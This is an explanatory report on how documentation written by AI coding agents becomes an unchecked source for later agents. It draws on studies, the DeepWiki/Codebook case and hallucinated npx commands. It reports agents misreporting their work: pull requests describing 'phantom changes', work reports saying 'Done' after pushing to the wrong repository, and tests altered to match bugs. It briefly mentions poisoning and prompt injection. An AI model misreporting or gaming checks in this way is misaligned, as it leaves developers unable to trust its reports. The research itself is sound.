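# AI-generated documentation as an unverified source for later AI systems

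## How documentation written by models becomes a source for later models

Software documentation explains what code does or how to use it, and ranges from a one-line comment beside a function to a manual on a website. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of it for other people. Language models now write some of it and read a lot of it, mostly as coding agents. These are systems, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a task. When an agent reads a document that an earlier model wrote, it may be relying on text that nobody checked, and a mistake there can pass into new code, tests and later documentation.

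In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) describe the agent as a loop. The surrounding program sends the model a task, and the model responds with a tool call, such as opening a file or running tests. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model judges the task finished. The agent keeps no memory between sessions, so whatever it learns about a particular project has to come through that text.

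The same researchers looked for traces of agents in 128,018 projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. They included only recently active, non-fork projects with at least ten stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. On 21 February 2026, 12.08% of the projects contained an agent's configuration or guidance file, and 11.51% of the remainder had commits or pull requests bearing an agent's mark, for a total of 22.20%. Correcting for agents that leave no mark on their commits raises the total to 28.66%, which gives the often-quoted "22% to 29% of active projects". The group's earlier paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), put the share at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. By early April 2026, the share was 26% to 33% for the older projects and 72% to 76% for projects created after August 2025, according to Robbes and colleagues' *Agentic Very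 Much!* (2026).

These numbers count agent use. They give no count of machine-written documents, and users can switch the traces off.

### What agents read and write

Here, "description" means any text that explains what code does or how to use it. Several kinds are older than agents. Comments sit inside the code, and a docstring is a comment in a fixed format attached to a function. A specification sets out how a program should behave, a README introduces a project, and a pull-request summary describes a proposed change.

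Some documentation exists mainly for machine readers. An agent loads a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session, and loads a skill file only for a particular kind of task. The AGENTS.md website describes the format as a README for agents and reports that over 60,000 open-source projects use it. A generated wiki is a set of explanatory pages that a model writes after reading a repository. An llms.txt file guides AI systems through a website's documentation. Anthropic's help page *How Claude remembers your project* opens with an instruction to fetch the site's llms.txt index before exploring further.

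Models draft many of these files. In Claude Code, the /init command has the model analyse the codebase and write a CLAUDE.md with build commands, test instructions and any conventions it finds. Claude Code also has what Anthropic calls auto memory, which stores notes the model writes for its own later use. According to the AGENTS.md site, most agents will draft an AGENTS.md file too. A finished context file need not show whether a person or a model wrote it.

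### The loop, step by step

In *Codified Context*, Vasilopoulos (2026), a chemist by background, reports building a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation in 70 days of part-time work, using only Claude Code to generate the code. Vasilopoulos also had the model write and update 34 specification documents for later sessions to consult.

The cycle starts when a model writes code from a request that leaves out details. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, examined about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. After excluding bugs that only a Python programmer could spot, they found that 43.6% to 46.7% of the rest came from underspecified prompts, where the model had made a plausible choice that the user hadn't asked for, such as filtering out records the user wanted to keep. The finished code contains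 that choice, but not the alternatives or any sign that there was a choice to make.

Before a refactoring of a game's equipment system, Vasilopoulos's agent searched for a document on how the game drops items, found none, and read about ten source files to write one. A model doing this may trace one function line by line and guess what another does from its name, and it can describe both with equal certainty. It doesn't have to record which files it opened, whether it ran anything, or where it was unsure. Vasilopoulos's abbreviated example of a specification has a core mechanism, a table of requirements, and a table of known failures with their fixes, but no field for how any of this information was established.

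More context is lost when the description is saved, because any hedging in the conversation disappears when the session ends. The saved file looks just like the other files in the repository.

Later an agent loads the file, or retrieves it by searching a store of documents and adding the results to the text the model reads. Vasilopoulos used an MCP server for retrieval (a service that gives agents tools or documents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard) and logged 1,478 calls to it across 218 sessions. When Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file into a session, it removes block-level HTML comments, and when it loads a rule file, it removes the metadata header. The comments are meant for human maintainers, and removing them saves space. But if a maintainer writes "nobody has checked this since March" in either place, other people on the team can read the warning, while the agent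 won't see it unless it opens the file directly.

Finally, the agent acts on the description, and its output becomes source material for the next one. In the item-drop case, the agent used the new specification as a design document while changing 14 source files. It then updated the specification, which was consulted in dozens of later sessions. If the first draft had contained a mistake, the agent might have written some of the new code to match it, and a model rereading that code would have found support for the mistake.

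Vasilopoulos reports that the arrangement mostly worked. The specification for saving games appeared in 74 sessions, five later features depended on it, and no save-related bug followed. This is one developer's project with no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the documents helped. Still, it shows that people build this loop on purpose and for sensible reasons, since an agent that retrieves a summary doesn't have to reread ten files.

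It is less clear how far agents defer to such files. Vasilopoulos writes that they "trust documentation absolutely". Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the model treats CLAUDE.md as context and that nothing enforces the file's instructions. How far a model defers depends partly on the instruction hierarchy, the trained ranking by which it obeys system and user messages ahead of text returned by tools.

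### Four ways a description can be wrong

Some descriptions are false from the start, because a model can hallucinate, or produce a plausible but false statement. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) reproduce a docstring that describes invented behaviour and the useless test that a model then built on it. Checking the project's history for changes won't expose such an error, because it didn't come from a change.

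Other statements were true when they were written. The growing mismatch between a description and code that has since changed is called drift, and a stale instruction is a single line that a later code change made wrong and nobody removed. Vasilopoulos had a combat specification that still referred to old character-statistics fields after a refactoring had replaced them. An agent followed it and routed damage calculations through the deprecated path, and the result looked fine until testing.

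A description can also present an intention as a fact. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 184 dependency rules (rules about which part of a program may import which) from context files. They confirmed that 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written, usually because of older code. The team wanted that architecture but didn't have it yet. An illustrative file in their paper includes a rule that makes the intention explicit: "Do not import 'moment'; we are replacing it." In such cases, it may be sensible to change the code rather than the rule.

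An attacker may also have planted the text. Poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful content where a model will retrieve it. That content may include a prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow instructions its user never gave.

An agent that sees only the sentence has little to tell these cases apart.

### A refund function

Take an invented shop that sells three mugs for $20. A customer returns one. A third of 2,000 cents is 666.67 cents, and the owner wants refunds rounded to the nearest cent, so the customer should get 667. The owner's request to the model didn't mention rounding, and the model wrote this:

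```python
def refund_cents(paid, bought, returned):
    return paid * returned // bought
```

The double slash divides and throws away the remainder. The customer gets 666 cents.

Suppose two sessions each document the function. The first produces "Returns the refund, rounded to the nearest cent," which is false of the code but happens to match what the owner wanted. The second produces "Returns the refund in whole cents; drops fractions by design." This describes the arithmetic accurately, but the words "by design" are made up and present a bug as intended behavior.

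A later agent asked to write tests from the first description will probably expect 667, and the test will fail because the code returns 666. If the agent reports the mismatch, the false description will have helped someone find the bug, but it may not report it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) point out in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* that automatic test generators treat the code as correct and repair or discard tests that fail. The agent might also "correct" the docstring to match the code, which yields something close to the second description. Or it might choose an input that doesn't expose the bug. Two returned mugs come to 1,333.33 cents, which becomes 1,333 whether the code rounds or truncates, so that test passes.

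The agent uses the second description to write a test that expects 666, and the test passes the first time. The code, description and test now agree, so to the next agent that reads them they look like three independent confirmations of a decision nobody made, even though all three come from one line. A provenance mark, which is attached to a text and records who or what produced it and from what source, could at least show this shared origin.

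Zhao and colleagues used real bugs to measure how faulty code affects the tests that models write. They took 318 faulty Java methods from Defects4J, a public collection of bugs with their fixes, and had 13 model configurations write tests from the faulty and fixed versions. Of the tests written from faulty code, 3.84% asserted the buggy behavior as correct, compared with 0.46% of those written from fixed code. Only 2.98% of the tests written from faulty code caught the bug, compared with 8.51% of those written from fixed code. The percentages are small because most tests never touch the bug. The models mostly date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but it isn't obvious that general ability helps, because the models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from fixed code also tended to write the most bug-asserting tests from faulty code (a correlation of 0.90).

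Even a careful reading of the refund code can't reveal the mistake, because the code doesn't record what the owner intended. A second shop could have an identical function and an accountant who really does want fractions dropped. A model that reads only the function has no basis for describing the two differently, so any confident statement about the owner's intent will be wrong for one of the shops. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about formal verification, where a tool can establish that code satisfies a written property but not that the property is what the user wanted.

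A model documenting a function can draw on more than its code, including names, neighbouring functions and a sense of what such functions usually do. Zhao and colleagues found that this extra information matters a lot. They had models look for errors in each faulty method and then write a docstring for the corrected behaviour. Two people judged the results for two of the models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15% of the docstrings preserved the bug and 62% described the right behaviour; with Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 21% and 47%. A description written from faulty code can therefore reveal the fault. For example, one method built an HTML tooltip without escaping the text, and the model inferred that it should escape it. The model could rely on convention there, since nearly everyone escapes HTML. But each shop decides for itself whether to round or truncate, so a model can only guess based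 on what shops usually do. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that a docstring produced with this technique "remains code-derived".

Most of the benefit also depended on hiding the code. In a simpler version of the experiment, without the instruction to look for errors, models given only a docstring wrote an average of 187 bug-catching tests each. When they were also given the faulty code, the average fell to 122, not far above the 104 from code alone. A coding agent working in a repository normally sees the code.

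Tests that assert buggy behavior tend to persist. Charoosaei and colleagues injected faults into 145 past pull requests from three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), choosing faults that the existing tests missed, and had a model write new tests for each. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the new tests enforced the fault, passing only on the faulty code, and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it by failing on that code. An ordinary test generator would have discarded the revealing tests, because it keeps only tests that pass on the code it is given. Several commits later, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. Whoever eventually fixes the refund function will therefore see a test fail and have to decide whether the test or the fix is wrong, and the docstring, which reads "drops fractions by design", will support the test.

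## Agents describing their own changes: 23,247 pull requests

Suppose an agent goes back to fix the refund function. On GitHub, it would normally submit the fix as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. A pull request has a title, a written description and a diff, which lists line by line what the change adds and removes. A maintainer looks at some or all of this and either merges the change or closes the request. The agent usually writes the description as well as the code. Both stay on GitHub, so a later agent can look up the description for an explanation of why a line changed.

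Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. The requests come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, and from projects with more than 100 stars. The study has no comparison group of human-written requests.

### How the score works

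Reading 23,247 diffs by hand wasn't practical, so the researchers gave each request a score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. File type measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, appear in the diff. Task type measures whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix" or "refactor". File type has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence of a mismatch.

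A pull request that scores below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and the team set the threshold at the value that best reproduced those labels.

Take an invented description of the refund fix: "Fix refund rounding. Refunds now round to the nearest cent. Adds a test." The diff changes one line and contains no test file. Scope might get 0.9, since a short text suits a small change, and task type 1.0, since the label is "bug fix". File type gets 0 because the test is missing. (These component values are invented too.)

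s = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.57

That is below 0.61, so the score correctly flags the request.

Suppose the agent does add a test file but gets the fix wrong. It replaces `paid * returned // bought` with `int(paid * returned / bought)`, which also drops the fraction, so the customer still gets 666 cents. The new test checks a return of two mugs, so it misses the bug and passes. The file-type score rises to 1.0 and the total to 0.97, even though the description's main statement is false.

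This follows from the weights, since a zero for file type caps the total at 0.60, which is low enough to flag a request on its own. If file type is 1.0, the request falls below the threshold only when the other two components add up to less than 0.7. The score therefore works well for detecting missing files and badly mismatched text, but it doesn't test whether a statement about the code's behavior is true. Gong and colleagues call it a heuristic proxy and warn that it may miss subtle mismatches and penalize short but accurate descriptions.

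### What the score found

The score flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%, with large differences between agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Flagged requests merged | Other requests merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
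| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

To find out what was wrong with the descriptions, the researchers labelled another 374 flagged requests, for a total of 974. They judged 432 of these partly or wholly misaligned. In 45.4% of the 432, or about 196 requests, the description listed changes that the agent hadn't made, which Gong and colleagues call "phantom changes". Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. These percentages are shares of the misaligned descriptions, not of all descriptions. The sample can't show how common misaligned descriptions are overall, because the researchers deliberately added flagged requests to it.

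Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's misaligned cases. Some may be abandoned work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that Copilot sometimes announced a job and never did it. Maintainers can easily spot and close an empty request, and they merged only 8 of Copilot's 234 flagged requests.

Copilot also accounts for much of the gap in acceptance. Overall, maintainers merged 28.3% of flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. Without Copilot, the rates calculated from the table are about 62% and 82%. A regression that controlled for agent, task type and size still linked inconsistency to lower acceptance, but it can't show that the description was the reason, because an agent that describes its work badly may also have done the work badly.

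Maintainers merged 115 of the flagged requests, 80 of them from Codex. Some of the 115 are probably false alarms. In the rest, a misleading description is attached to code the project uses, and an agent searching the project's history can retrieve that description.

### What the 1.7% leaves out

On the 600 labelled requests, the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. These figures work out to 42 misaligned requests in the sample. The score flagged 31 requests, 23 of which were misaligned, and missed the other 19 misaligned ones.

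Multiplying the 406 flagged requests by the precision, 0.742, leaves about 301 real cases. Dividing that by the recall, 0.548, to allow for missed cases gives about 550 requests, or 2.4%. This estimate is probably too low. The researchers spread their sample across the range of scores, so about 5% of it fell below the threshold, compared with 1.7% of all requests. The extra low-scoring requests make the recall look higher than it would be in the full collection.

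Another estimate uses the 569 sampled requests that passed, of which 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. If the same rate held for all 22,841 requests that passed, about 760 cases would have been missed, and the total misalignment rate would be about 4.6%. That may be too high, since the sample could also contain too many borderline passes. A rate between 2% and 5% seems reasonable, though it depends heavily on those 19 requests.

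The 1.7% figure covers only descriptions that the labellers judged clearly misaligned. Gong and colleagues counted partially aligned requests as aligned, so the figure could easily exclude a mostly accurate description with one false sentence.

Textual similarity doesn't reliably show whether a description is accurate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found consistently high similarity between agents' descriptions and their diffs, and concluded that the descriptions were generally coherent with the edits. But "rounds to the nearest cent" and "drops fractions of a cent" are about the same subject, so either could score as similar to the refund diff. When Gong and colleagues used a similarity model to detect mismatches, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct.

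A pull request with an accurate description can still leave the project's other documents out of date. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 29,669 agent pull requests from AIDev and found that 63.2% changed code without touching any documentation file. Devin had the lowest rate of inconsistent descriptions but the highest rate of code changes without documentation, at 72.8%. These aren't confirmed errors, because many changes need no new documentation and the count leaves out comments and docstrings. Still, the gaps tended to last. When a request changed a code file without touching documentation, a later request that changed the same file also updated documentation within 90 days in only 24% of cases, compared with 48% when the original request had included documentation.

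### Checking the facts in comments

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) checked generated comments against code by hand, on a much smaller scale, in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*. Three models each wrote comments for 180 Java methods, giving 540 comments. The researchers counted a comment as inaccurate if any statement in it was false. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments were inaccurate, as were a third of GPT-3.5's and at least half of StarCoder's. These models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

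One mistaken comment said that a method threw an exception when a parameter wasn't positive, but the method returned "not a number". A programmer who trusted that comment might write an exception handler that never runs and let the bad value pass into later calculations. Another comment said that a method accepted every compression format in a list, but the original human-written comment limited it to four. As in the refund case, the method's code didn't show that limit.

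Kang and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write tests from 141 of its own comments without seeing the method bodies. Tests based on accurate comments passed more often, an early sign that running code could help expose false documentation.

A later study appears to give a much lower error rate. In *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026) rated generated comments for 273 methods and 142 classes from three large Java projects, and judged only 1.8% of the method comments entirely incorrect. The human ratings covered one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the same version Kang and colleagues had used.

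The same model's measured error rate is a third in one study and 1.8% in the other, and most of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Guelman and colleagues compared each generated comment with the human original on a four-point scale and reserved the lowest score for comments that were entirely wrong, so a comment with one false detail could receive a middling score. Another 20.9% of the method comments needed significant revision, but their example of this left out details about a shutdown period and contained nothing false. The code samples also differed, because Kang and colleagues picked methods with long human comments, and these methods may be harder to describe.

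People also make these mistakes. While preparing their sample, Guelman and colleagues replaced 6% of the original comments because at least one reviewer thought they described the code inaccurately.

Commit messages, the short notes that accompany each saved change, are closer to pull-request descriptions. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, checked messages from three small models they had trained for the task. Depending on the model, 14.2% to 21.6% contained hallucinations. One message described a fix for "protocol version 3" when the change added support for versions below 3. The rate for code-review comments was 42.8% to 47.0%, partly because a reviewer has to find a problem as well as describe a change. That rate also includes comments that only summarized the change, which fail at the task but aren't necessarily false.

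### Newer agents reporting on their work

AIDev ends in August 2025. The most recent evidence concerns a slightly different kind of text, the work report that an agent usually sends the user when it finishes a task. An agent that resumes the task later may rely on this report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 such reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, against the records of what the agents had done, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%).

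This doesn't mean that agents became twenty times less reliable after 2025. Yang and colleagues checked individual claims and counted a report if it contained a single bad one. Bad claims included those that went beyond the evidence, even if nobody had shown them to be false. Work reports also cover things that a diff can't show, such as whether a test ran or which version reached production.

The rate of unfaithfulness depends on whether one counts claims or reports. Yang and colleagues' results for their automatic detector imply that about 484 of 2,356 claims, or 20.5%, were unfaithful, while 37% of reports contained at least one such claim. The average report had nearly six claims, so if the unfaithful ones were scattered at random, roughly 70% of reports would contain at least one. The actual share is lower because unfaithful claims cluster, with three or more in 57 of the reports.

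Many unfaithful claims come after an agent has done real work. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another added four to-do files to the existing six and reported 14 pending items. The wrong total also ended up in the status file STATE.md, and the agent corrected it only after the user asked how 6 had become 14.

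Agents seem more reliable when they admit a shortfall. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, identified nine final reports that were contradicted by the records, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked on both development cases, although it had never run that version of the file. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure.

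Results look better in small, controlled tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on small repositories in which a shortcut would look like a finished job. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported success after taking the shortcut. That failure is narrower than making an unsupported claim somewhere in a long report, and a short task offers fewer chances to make such a claim.

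*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, found that problems between developers and agents became less common over time, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them, so it is unclear whether self-reporting got better or worse. The study also counted only problems that developers objected to, which may leave out inaccurate reports they didn't notice. Documentation accounts for just 3.6% of the problems that Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) collected from commits, chats and interviews in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, but this may also be an undercount, because developers are less likely to notice a wrong comment than a crash.

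A model used to check agents' claims can accept unsupported ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, also studied SWE-chat and had a model judge whether the session logs supported the agents' claims. Hand coding of 99 sampled claims found 63 unsupported, 37 of which the model had accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's error rate.

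They measured omissions separately and did draw conclusions about them. Across 5,851 sessions, an agent's final report mentioned about one in eleven of its actions. A useful summary has to leave out most actions, but a later agent that has only the report can't tell whether the first agent ran a check without mentioning it or never ran it.

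## DeepWiki and the editor extension that was never released

DeepWiki, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, generates wikis that cover whole GitHub repositories. A model writes the pages, though it may draw on comments and READMEs that people wrote. Anyone can request a wiki for any public repository, so someone outside the project may publish one without the maintainers knowing. A pull-request description, by contrast, appears beside the diff it describes, and the maintainers can reject both.

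### From repository to wiki

ZenML's *Auto-Generated Codebase Documentation and Intelligence at Scale* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cognition, describes the process. A program first scores the repository's files and the connections between them, using the folder structure, the references between functions and classes, the change history and, where available, data from running the software. It builds a graph from the scores and groups closely connected files into clusters, which should roughly match the main systems in the codebase. A model uses the clusters to write a table of contents and then the individual pages, which link to each other and to the source code. In the newer version, the model can also pull in extra clusters or score more files as needed.

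Cognition considers the table of contents the hardest part, because it determines which parts of the code get a page and how prominent each one looks. An accurate page about an unimportant folder can still mislead people if it comes first.

The source links can point to a range of lines, such as lines 1 to 100 of a file. A wiki page about the refund function could link "drops fractions of a cent" to the line with the double slash, so a reader could check the statement in seconds, which few READMEs allow.

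### The Codebook case

Codebook is a spell checker for code that plugs into text editors. It started with Zed, and volunteers added support for other editors, but not for VS Code, Microsoft's popular editor. In the blog post *DeepWiki and the loss of control*, Codebook's maintainer describes finding a wiki for the project on DeepWiki that gave a VS Code extension as the main way to install Codebook. The maintainer had started writing such an extension, but it didn't work, it wasn't in the VS Code marketplace, and Codebook's main documentation didn't mention it.

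The maintainer complained on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The maintainer says that someone who apparently worked on DeepWiki replied defensively, pointing out that the extension's code was in the repository.

That was true, and besides code, the folder had its own README with installation instructions and a changelog that mentioned an initial release. A person who found the folder could have made the same mistake. The maintainer thinks few people would, because users rarely read source code unless they have a specific problem, so a folder of unfinished work does little harm until a wiki advertises it.

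### Existing code and supported features

The two sides were arguing about different claims. One was that the code exists, which anyone can check by opening the repository. The other was that the feature is supported, meaning the maintainers offer it to users, expect it to work and will deal with bug reports about it. Repositories contain plenty of unsupported code, such as experiments, abandoned attempts and internal tools.

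A link to source code supports only the claim that the code exists. It can't show whether the extension is in the marketplace, which is outside the repository, or whether the maintainer wants people to use it. It also can't show whether the extension works, because somebody has to run it to find out. The link may even make the error more convincing, because a reader who follows it finds a VS Code extension, as the wiki described, and may feel that they have checked the claim.

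The main README covered the supported editors and left out VS Code, which was the best evidence in the repository that the extension had not been released. A generator that looks for text to back up each statement will find the extension's folder but can easily miss this omission, because there is no sentence to link to. To catch the problem, it would have to compare the folder with the README or search the marketplace for the extension.

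Someone who works on the office suite LibreOffice similarly complained that its DeepWiki page presented Buck as the build system. The repository does contain Buck files, but apparently for publishing Java libraries, not for building the suite.

Errors like these may be more common than pure invention. In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) had seven agents update the user documentation of open-source projects, and audited 1,267 of the resulting patches. They found fabricated content in 6.1% of the patches and technical inaccuracies in 36.6%. In 33.1%, the agent had missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption, which fairly describes what went wrong with Codebook. The agents were editing existing documentation, though, so the percentages don't carry over to wikis.

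### How a page reaches an agent

Cognition's *The DeepWiki MCP Server* (May 2025) announced a free service, with no login, that gives agents access to every repository on DeepWiki's public site. The service has three tools, which return a wiki's structure, return its contents, and answer questions about the repository. An agent helping someone set up Codebook in VS Code could ask how to install it and receive the wrong answer as a tool result. The agent might then search for the unreleased extension or try to build the unfinished code from source.

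The page in the Codebook case was wrong, but there is no evidence that it misled an agent. The maintainer worries that search engines and bots will repeat what it says, though the post doesn't give an example.

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a slightly closer case with another wiki generator, LangChain's open-source OpenWiki. In the experiment, an agent regenerated code using OpenWiki's documentation. For one task, the existing code gave results that depended on order, but the task required results that didn't. As with the refund function, the documentation accurately described code that did the wrong thing. The agent reproduced the order-dependent behavior and failed, but it also failed without any documentation, so the wiki didn't cause the failure.

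According to ZenML, Cognition treats code and commits as primary sources and its generated wikis as less authoritative, because each layer of summary can add errors. The company also thinks a wiki for agents should often omit questionable information rather than risk misleading them. That seems sensible, but it only helps if the generator recognizes what is questionable, and a folder with code, a README and a changelog gives it no obvious reason for doubt.

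### What maintainers report

Opinions of DeepWiki vary a lot, sometimes within one person's account. Codebook's maintainer liked the layout and the source links, but found at least one minor factual error in every section they looked at. In the forum post *Important Consideration*, a maintainer of several packages for OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, calls DeepWiki very useful for getting an overview of a codebase, but says users have reported "bugs" that were really mistakes in the wiki, including wrong descriptions of configuration options. The maintainer also concedes that OpenWrt's official documentation is often minimal, outdated or missing, so telling users to ignore the wiki may leave them with nothing.

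In the thread *AI-Generated Documentation(Deepwiki) + Julia*, the author of a package for the Julia programming language found the general description acceptable but the details badly wrong. Another participant asked DeepWiki how to use a different package and thought the answer looked fine at first glance.

Other maintainers promote their wikis. In *Add DeepWiki badge to README*, markphelps (2026) proposed linking to DeepWiki from the front page of Cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, and a colleague approved and merged the change. Some maintainers send new volunteers to DeepWiki to find their way around complicated code. A volunteer who reads the code alongside the wiki has a decent chance of catching a mistake, but a user who only wants to install the program probably won't check the code.

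These accounts can't show how often the pages are wrong, since people with strong opinions are more likely to post. Several users noticed that the wikis were best for projects that already had good documentation. If so, the wikis may be least reliable for poorly documented projects, where people need them most.

### What CodeWikiBench measures

Benchmarks offer a more systematic comparison, but their scores are easy to misread. *CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) introduces an open-source wiki generator of the same name and a benchmark, CodeWikiBench, to compare it with DeepWiki and two other systems. The benchmark covers seven repositories in seven programming languages.

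For each repository, models read the project's official documentation and turn it into a rubric, a tree of topics that a good wiki should cover. Three models, one of which also helps to write the rubrics, act as judges. They search the generated wiki for each specific requirement at the bottom of the tree and decide, yes or no, whether it covers that requirement adequately. The requirement's score *s* is the average of their answers. Each topic higher up gets the weighted average of the items below it:

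S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weights *w* reflect how important each item is, and the score at the top of the tree is the wiki's result.

CodeWiki averaged 68.79% and DeepWiki 64.06%, a difference of about 4.7 points. More than half of that comes from one repository, Puppeteer, where CodeWiki led by 18.54 points. Without it, the average lead falls to about 2.4 points. DeepWiki did better on the C and C++ repositories.

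DeepWiki's 64% measures how well its documentation meets the requirements in a rubric, not what share of its statements are true. Suppose a rubric for Codebook has four equally weighted requirements: spell checking, configuration, supported languages and the Zed extension. A wiki that adequately covers all but the languages scores 75%. If it adds a page recommending the VS Code extension, it still scores 75%, because no requirement concerns VS Code. If it deletes its accurate page on configuration, its score drops to 50%. Omitting a required topic therefore lowers the score, but a false statement about a topic outside the rubric doesn't.

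The Codebook error would be especially hard for this method to catch. The rubric comes from the official documentation, which left out the extension because it wasn't ready. Even on topics the rubric covers, the judges work from the wiki and the rubric, not the source code. Hoang and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has comprehensively checked the rubrics by hand.

### Later benchmarks

A newer comparison, *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026), scores accuracy separately. The researchers tested their own documentation system against several others, including DeepWiki, on 20 Python repositories. A model judge rated 81.5% of the claims in DeepWiki's pages as supported by the source code. DeepWiki's completeness score was higher, at 92.0%, but half of that score was for page format, on which the researchers gave it full marks by default.

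The remaining 18.5% is the closest figure here to an error rate for DeepWiki, but it depends on one model's judgment, and some of those claims may be unsupported without being false. The measure also has the same weakness as a source link. The claim "Codebook has a VS Code extension" could pass because the code for one exists, even though the extension was never released.

In *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether documentation helps a model answer questions about a project. In one task, the model had to decide whether a particular version of the software included a given feature. With passages from DeepWiki, two models averaged 52% to 56% correct when present and absent features were weighted equally; guessing would give 50%. With passages from the best documentation generator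 in the study, they reached 62% to 70%. DeepWiki's low scores may mostly reflect missing detail, since it summarizes whole modules, while the best generator describes individual functions and classes.

Wikis can still help an agent. Wang and colleagues gave an agent 57 real bug reports and feature requests. It resolved 25 by searching the code alone and 27 with DeepWiki's text, a difference that could easily be chance. In *DeepDiscovery* (2026), agents using generated documentation found 88.0% to 88.2% of the files relevant to a task, compared with 88.9% for an agent without it. Neither result suggests that wikis routinely mislead agents, though a few bad pages could do so without changing the average much.

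### Correcting or removing a page

Maintainers now have some control over what the wiki contains. According to Devin's documentation, they can add a file called `.devin/wiki.json` to the repository, with notes for the model and a list of pages to write. Codebook's file could include a note such as "The VS Code extension is unfinished; do not list it as an installation method." The file must list every page the maintainer wants, up to 30 for an ordinary account, because DeepWiki then writes only those. Someone also has to regenerate the wiki afterwards. The notes guide the model, but the documentation does not guarantee that the model will follow them.

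Codebook's maintainer added a note to the extension's README to tell language models not to recommend the extension. Any agent that opens the file can see the note, whether or not it uses DeepWiki.

The OpenWrt maintainer says DeepWiki doesn't regenerate a wiki when its repository changes, though people can edit the pages by hand. Summify's machine-written summary of an interview with DeepWiki's makers mentions automatic updates for projects that display the DeepWiki badge, so maintainers may have to advertise the pages to have them updated automatically.

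Removal is harder, and the OpenWrt maintainer says it's impossible. Devin's guide to DeepWiki describes no procedure for removing public wikis. Devin's API has a command for removing a repository from indexing, but it is for organizations managing repositories in their own accounts. One open-source author who wrote to the company got an immediate opt-out, while another says the request went unanswered.

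All of these remedies require the maintainer to know the wiki exists, but a stranger can create one without telling them. Codebook's maintainer would prefer projects to opt in and see the pages before publication.

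## Install commands for packages that did not exist

Codebook's VS Code extension existed as unfinished code, but agents also come across instructions to install packages that nobody has written. Such a command normally fails harmlessly. But public package registries let almost anyone claim an unused name, so the same command can later run a stranger's code even though the document hasn't changed.

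### A blend of two real names

npm is the main registry for JavaScript packages, and it comes with a command called `npx`. The command looks for a program in the current project and, if the program isn't there, offers to download the package of that name from npm and run it. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen, who writes for the security company Aikido, describes a search for npx commands whose packages nobody had published. Eriksen started in July 2025 with the READMEs and scripts of npm packages, and added GitHub in December. One missing package, react-codeshift, appeared in more than 200 repositories.

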